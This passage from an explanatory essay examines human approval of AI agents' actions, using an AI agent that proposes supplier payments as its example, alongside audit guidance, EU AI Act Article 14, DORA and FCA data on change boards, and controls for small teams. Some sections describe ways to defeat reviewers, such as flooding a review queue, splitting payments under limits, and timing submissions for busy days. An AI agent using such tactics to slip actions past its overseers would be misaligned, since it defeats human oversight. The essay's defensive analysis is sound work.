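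The alert is staff guidance on applying the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard 5*, since renumbered AS 2201, and creates no new rules. According to the alert, confirming that a reviewer signed off gives little or no evidence, by itself, that the review works. An auditor should find out what the reviewer compares, how big a difference prompts an investigation, and what the reviewer did about the differences she found.

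Repeating the check on a few approved payments isn't enough to answer those questions. If the accountant catches only 18% of errors, about 1.6% of the payments she approves are wrong. An auditor who re-checks 25 of them has roughly a 66% chance of finding no error, so he could conclude that a failing control works. He would learn more by looking at payments she should have questioned, such as those with no matching delivery, and seeing what she did with them.

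### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The Act classes many systems used in hiring and credit scoring as high-risk. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

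These provisions cover much of what an approver needs. For example, the power to disregard or reverse an output is close to the condition that a refusal must hold. Article 26 adds that organizations using such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But Article 14 deals mainly with what auditors call design, and it doesn't set a detection rate or require anyone to measure one.

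Article 14(5) goes further for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a street camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people with the necessary authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The word "separately" matters, given how seldom the nurses in Sydney checked a dose independently. EU or national law can waive the requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match could do great harm.

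The Act's explanatory recital 73 relaxes the rule further by allowing one of the two people to be the person operating the system, so a requester can be one of the two approvers. It also says that automatically recording the separate verifications in the system's logs could be enough. Such logs can show that two people pressed a button at different times, but not that the second person looked at the face.

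These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law that took effect on July 27 postponed them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, including biometric identification, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Companies could use the extra time to run planted-error tests on their overseers, though the Act doesn't require this. The agent proposing packaging payments would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 14 would not apply to it.

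### Rituals of verification

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, described a wider pattern in such procedures in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). He traced the spread of audits through British public life in the 1980s and 1990s, from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors can rarely judge directly whether a hospital treats patients well, so they examine its systems for checking itself. The hospital responds by building systems that are easy to audit. The audit can then reassure everyone while revealing little about the treatment. When a scandal exposes the gap, people usually demand more auditing.

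Approval steps for AI agents invite the same criticism. The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* warns that when staff have to approve hundreds of low-risk recommendations, having a human present can make everyone feel that someone has managed the risk. It suggests asking instead whether the reviewer can recognize that the system is wrong and whether there is a clear way to correct it.

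The main reply to Power is that a record can be valuable even if the approval behind it stopped nothing. According to a New York Times account in October 2010, Bradbury's volunteer lawyer, Thomas Cox, became suspicious because the person who had signed her papers was a "limited signing officer". Without a name on the affidavit, he would have had nobody to question. ProPublica could calculate the 1.2 seconds because Cigna had kept count. Records also helped Cigna. The judge accepted that three plaintiffs' claims had not gone through PxDx because there were no PxDx denial letters for them.

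Records can also deter fraud if people think someone may check them. Benjamin Olken tested this in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with government money (*Monitoring Corruption*, 2007). All the villages had to account for their spending, but raising the chance of a government audit from about 4% to certainty cut the share of spending that went missing by about 8 percentage points.

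Even a small chance that each payment will be re-checked becomes a large risk for someone who steals repeatedly. If the internal auditor samples 600 of the month's 19,900 payments, each has a 3% chance of selection. A purchasing manager who slips in ten false payments a month has about a 26% chance of having at least one sampled in the first month, and about a 97% chance over a year. The auditor still has to recognize the payment as false, and he needs the approval record to find out who approved it. The prospect of a re-check does much less to prevent honest errors, because a manager who doesn't know that an invoice is wrong sees no risk in signing it.

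## The cost of separation, and what small teams use instead

A second reader can cost a company more than she saves. In the running example, an unchecked payment carries an expected loss of $100. Under the detection curve assumed earlier, that justified paying an accountant to check it for nearly eight minutes. If each wrong payment cost $50 instead of $5,000, the expected loss would be $1. The first minute of checking would then save 39 cents and cost $1, so only the risk of fraud could justify it.

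Separation also causes delay. An accountant who spends five minutes on each payment and has 400 minutes a day for this work finishes 80. If 100 arrive each day, 400 are waiting after 20 working days, and a new one waits five days. By then the company may have lost a discount for prompt payment, and the purchasing manager may have forgotten why the invoice differed from the order. *Continuous Delivery Office Hours*, from Octopus Deploy, which sells software-release tools, describes the same loss of context among developers, who start new work while their old changes wait for approval.

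A second reader can also make the first one careless. Suppose the manager reads the payments his agent proposes and catches half of the 40 wrong ones each day, so 20 go out. The company then hires an accountant who catches 60% of the wrong payments that reach her. If the manager keeps reading, 8 wrong payments go out each day. If he stops because checking is now her job, 16 go out, and the company pays her salary to stop 4 more wrong payments a day instead of 12.

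### Approval boards in software companies

The best-known evidence against outside approval comes from DORA, a Google Cloud research program that surveys people who build and run software. Many companies send significant changes to a *change advisory board*, a group outside the team that wrote them. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019) found that respondents whose organizations required approval from such a board or a senior manager were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. It found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

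Low performers made up 12% of the sample. They typically needed between one and six months to get a finished change into use, and about half of their changes caused trouble. If we assume that half the respondents worked under a formal process, about 17% of that group would be low performers, compared with about 7% of the others.

DORA surveyed almost 1,000 people that year. It had no list of everyone in the field to draw from, so it used *snowball sampling*, which meant contacting people it and its sponsors knew, advertising on social media and asking respondents to pass the survey on. Respondents rated statements about how their organization approved changes, and reported how often their main application changed and how often a change failed. DORA then looked for statistical relationships among these answers, which were all collected at one point in time.

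That design allows several explanations of the result. DORA defined low performers partly by how long a change takes to go live, and waiting for a board lengthens that time. Organizations also tend to add approvals after a run of bad releases, as DORA points out, so the failures may have come before the board.

The finding on failed changes has a different weakness. Respondents reported their failure rates in bands, and the lowest band ran from 0% to 15%. If a board cut a team's failure rate from 12% to 4%, the team would stay in the same band. The typical team in each of the three better groups was already in that band, so for many teams the survey could not have detected a benefit.

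DORA tested one explanation for why boards might do harm. More approvals slow a team down, so it releases larger batches less often, and a larger batch is more likely to break something. The data fitted this explanation. Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* quotes a book based on DORA's 2014–2017 surveys, which found that outside approval was associated with slower delivery and had no correlation with the failure rate. *The New Change Management*, by the research firm Forrester, reports that sending every change to a board had no correlation with better availability or fewer failures. But it also found that effective change management in general was associated with much better availability.

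The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, had better data because it could ask firms for their records. Its *Implementing technology change* analyzed more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. Boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year. About 3.8% of major changes caused an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes.

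As with the accountant, a high approval rate doesn't show that a board is useless, and major changes are already riskier. But a board that rejected nothing in a year prevented failures only if it got people to improve their changes before or during the review. The FCA suggests that many boards do more to keep changes from conflicting with each other than to test whether each one is safe.

The FCA's results also give only partial support to the case against formality. Firms that made smaller, more frequent releases had more success, as DORA's research would suggest, but so did firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year. The FCA also lists both peer review and manual testing as prone to human error.

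DORA recommends replacing boards with peer review, which still separates the author from the approver. DORA agrees that nobody should control a process from end to end. It proposes that another team member approve every change, that the software record who approved it, and that automated tests and limits catch what people miss. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* explains that people far from a change may not understand its implications. The evidence is therefore about how close the approver should be to the change. Even a nearby approver can be slow. According to Warden's summary in *Google’s 2023 State of DevOps Report*, a later DORA survey linked faster code reviews to 50% better software delivery.

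For payments, some distance between author and reviewer is justified. A reviewer on the author's team knows the work, but she also shares the team's deadlines and may share its rewards. In the experiments on corruption, shared rewards made people more willing to go along. A team can accept this risk when most faults are honest mistakes and easy to reverse, but the packaging company also has to guard against fraud. It can still follow DORA's advice on delay by having the accountant use the delivery log to decide on each payment as it arrives, instead of holding a meeting every two weeks.

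### Too few people to divide the work

A business with an owner, one bookkeeper and an AI agent can't give four duties to four people. In *Addressing Problems with the Segregation of Duties in Smaller Companies*, Audrey Gramling and colleagues (2010) examined what American companies disclosed about inadequate separation of duties. Companies with a market value under $75 million were much more likely to report it, though they gave varying amounts of detail. Such companies first had to assess their own controls in 2007 and 2008, and 30.7% of those that did so reported problems, according to a count by the research firm Audit Analytics in Compliance Week. Inadequate separation of duties was a common reason.

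Small teams that can't separate duties usually use a compensating control instead, which GAO accepts from federal agencies in the same position. UCLA's *Segregation of Duties (Preventive & Detective)* requires the university's small departments to have a supervisor review the work in detail. PCAOB's *Staff Views* (2009), guidance for auditors of small companies, describes an office-furniture dealer where one employee holds the key to a storeroom and also keeps the inventory records. The purchasing manager makes spot checks and compares the stock with the general ledger, which that employee can't alter.

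That arrangement works against the storekeeper because he can't alter one of the records. It works less well against the purchasing manager, who does the spot checks himself. If he orders parts that never arrive, the company may not find out until the year-end count.

The cheapest control for the owner is to read the bank statement, which the bank should send directly to her because a bookkeeper who opens it first could alter it. Many owners prefer to keep the authority to sign checks. ACFE's *Segregation Of Duties: Remember, Trust Is Not A Control* warns that signing checks isn't enough, because an embezzler can hide a theft elsewhere in the books, and recommends that owners also look at journal entries and changes to the supplier list. The owner can spot an unfamiliar payee on the statement, but she can't tell from it whether a familiar supplier was paid for boxes that never came. The money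 may also have been gone for a month by the time she reads it.

A *spending limit* caps the loss without anyone having to notice an error. If the bank refuses any payment by the agent above $1,000 and any total above $5,000 a day, the agent can't lose more than $5,000 in a day. But it could still send out $100,000 over 20 working days, in payments that each look small. The limit also doesn't protect the account if the bookkeeper can raise it, or if it is only written in the agent's instructions.

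*Delayed execution* gives the owner time to object. The software might notify her of each new payment, hold it for two days and then send it unless she cancels. This catches mistakes that she would recognize at a glance. But if she is traveling or has stopped reading the notices, a wrong payment still goes out after the delay, and a thief who knows her calendar can schedule one for when she is away.

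Some actions can be made *reversible*. When an agent deletes a file, for example, the software can move it to a folder that the agent can't empty and keep it there for 30 days. The owner still has to notice within that time that the file is missing, and a confidential email sent to the wrong customer can't be undone this way. Companies also need to test the reversal before they depend on it. AWS's *Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends testing it every quarter so that companies don't first discover during an incident that it's broken.

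Finally, an outsider can *sample* past payments. The Washington State Auditor's *Segregation of Duties* (2019), a handbook for small local governments, suggests that two neighboring communities check each other's books, so neither has to pay for another employee. Tracy Coenen of Sequence Inc., a forensic accounting firm, recommends surprise reviews several times a year. If a business makes 600 payments a quarter and the outsider checks 60 at random, a single false payment has a 10% chance of being checked. If the bookkeeper makes one every week throughout the quarter, the chance that at least one is checked rises to about 75%. The outsider has to draw the sample from the bank's list of payments, because the ledger may omit a false one. Sampling offers little protection against a single large theft by someone who then leaves.

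None of these controls does much to restrain the owner. COSO notes that managers of small entities can often dominate what happens there and override controls to make results look better. This may not concern anyone else if all the money is the owner's, but a lender or outside shareholder needs a reviewer whom the owner can't overrule.

### Checking everything or checking a selection

Larger companies face a similar shortage when agents produce more than people can read. The packaging company's accountant has 400 minutes for 1,000 payments, 20 of which are wrong. If she reads them all, she has 0.4 minutes for each and, under the assumed curve, catches about 3.6 of the wrong ones.

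Suppose a program now flags 100 payments that look risky, for instance because the delivery log shows no match or the supplier's bank account is new. If 16 of the 20 wrong payments are among them, she can spend four minutes on each flagged payment and catch 86% of the 16, or about 13.8. The other 900 payments, including 4 wrong ones, go out unread. Her day costs the company the same as before, but the loss falls from about $82,000 to $31,000.

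Selective review stops more wrong payments than skimming everything only if the flagged tenth contains at least 4.2 of the 20 wrong payments, about twice its share by chance. A hundred payments chosen at random would contain 2 wrong ones on average, and she would stop only 1.7, fewer than by skimming everything. The company can keep track of this by including unflagged payments in the internal auditor's monthly sample. If he checks 600 of the month's payments, he should find about 2 wrong ones among the unflagged ones. Finding 10 would mean that the program was now missing most of the errors.

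The requester must not control which payments the program flags. If the purchasing manager writes the rules, he can exempt his favorite supplier. He must also be unable to avoid a limit by splitting a purchase. Three invoices of $5,000 each would pass a rule that flags anything above $6,000, so the program should add up payments over several weeks by supplier, by purchase order and by receiving bank account, in case two suppliers share an account.

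Extra harmless payments that trigger a flag can weaken selective review without any change to the rules. If the manager's agents send in 300 of them, the accountant has one minute for each of 400 flagged payments, and she stops about 6.3 wrong ones instead of 13.8. The company should watch the number of flagged payments per requester and limit how many each requester can have waiting for review.

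AWS's *Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* applies selective review to agents in general. It sorts their actions by impact and by how easily someone can undo them. Low-risk, reversible actions go ahead, medium-risk ones go ahead without approval but with a notice to an operator, and high-risk or irreversible ones wait for a person to approve them. A separate policy layer enforces these tiers before the agent can act.

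AWS proposes similar tiers for changes to the agent itself, with minor changes to the wording of its instructions needing only automated tests. That is reasonable for correcting a spelling mistake, but removing "only" from "pay only suppliers on the approved list" is also a small edit, and it lifts a restriction on payments. Someone other than the person making a change should therefore decide whether it counts as minor.

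### Emergencies and missed deadlines

Suppose the packing line runs out of boxes at nine in the evening, after the accountant who approves payments has gone home, and a supplier will deliver more overnight if the company pays now. If the company never allows payment without prior approval, it will lose a night's production or its staff will find a way around the rule. It is better to plan for emergency payments that someone approves afterwards.

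Approval afterwards can't stop a payment, so it is a detective control, even though the word "approval" suggests a preventive one. Emergency payments therefore need limits that apply before the review. The company could cap each one at $10,000, allow it only to suppliers already on the list, and have the accountant examine it the next morning. Someone other than the purchasing manager should decide whether a payment is urgent, because people committing fraud often claim to be in a hurry. The exception for "urgent business need" in the bank guidance SR 26-2 is risky for the same reason.

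In the FCA's sample, emergency changes made up 3% to 5% of all changes, but almost 20% at some firms. When nearly a fifth of changes skip the normal checks, either the systems are in poor shape or staff are labelling ordinary changes as emergencies to avoid the queue. The FCA found a link with old technology, which supports the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second. About 1.5% of emergency changes caused a new incident, a slightly lower rate than for other changes. This is weak evidence that skipping steps is safe, because an incident was often already open and staff may have logged any further damage under it. DORA advises making the normal process fast enough to use in an emergency, which would remove much of the need for an exception.

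AWS observes that a change waiting several days for an absent approver may get dropped or bypassed. For higher-risk changes, it recommends passing the request to a backup approver, and for low-risk ones it allows automatic approval if the deadline passes. For agents' actions, it recommends a second reviewer or a safe default when the first reviewer doesn't respond in time.

Automatic approval weakens the control most when the load is highest. Suppose an accountant spends four minutes on each payment, in no particular order, and the software approves whatever she hasn't reached by evening. She reads 100 payments a day and stops about 1.7 wrong ones, however many come in. She catches 86% of the errors on a day with 100 payments, 9% with 1,000 and 4% with 2,000. A requester who wants a payment to go through unread can submit it on the busiest day of the month, or submit enough extra requests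 to create a busy day. The log will show unread payments as approved, just like those she read and approved, unless the software marks them differently.

Holding a payment also costs money, and the company can compare that cost with the expected loss from releasing the payment unread. In the selective scheme, 16 of 100 flagged payments are wrong, so releasing one unread costs $800 on average. Few late fees are that high, so a flagged payment should stay on hold until somebody reads it. For an unflagged payment, the expected loss is about $22, and a week's delay could easily cost more, so the company might as well send it at once and record that nobody reviewed it.
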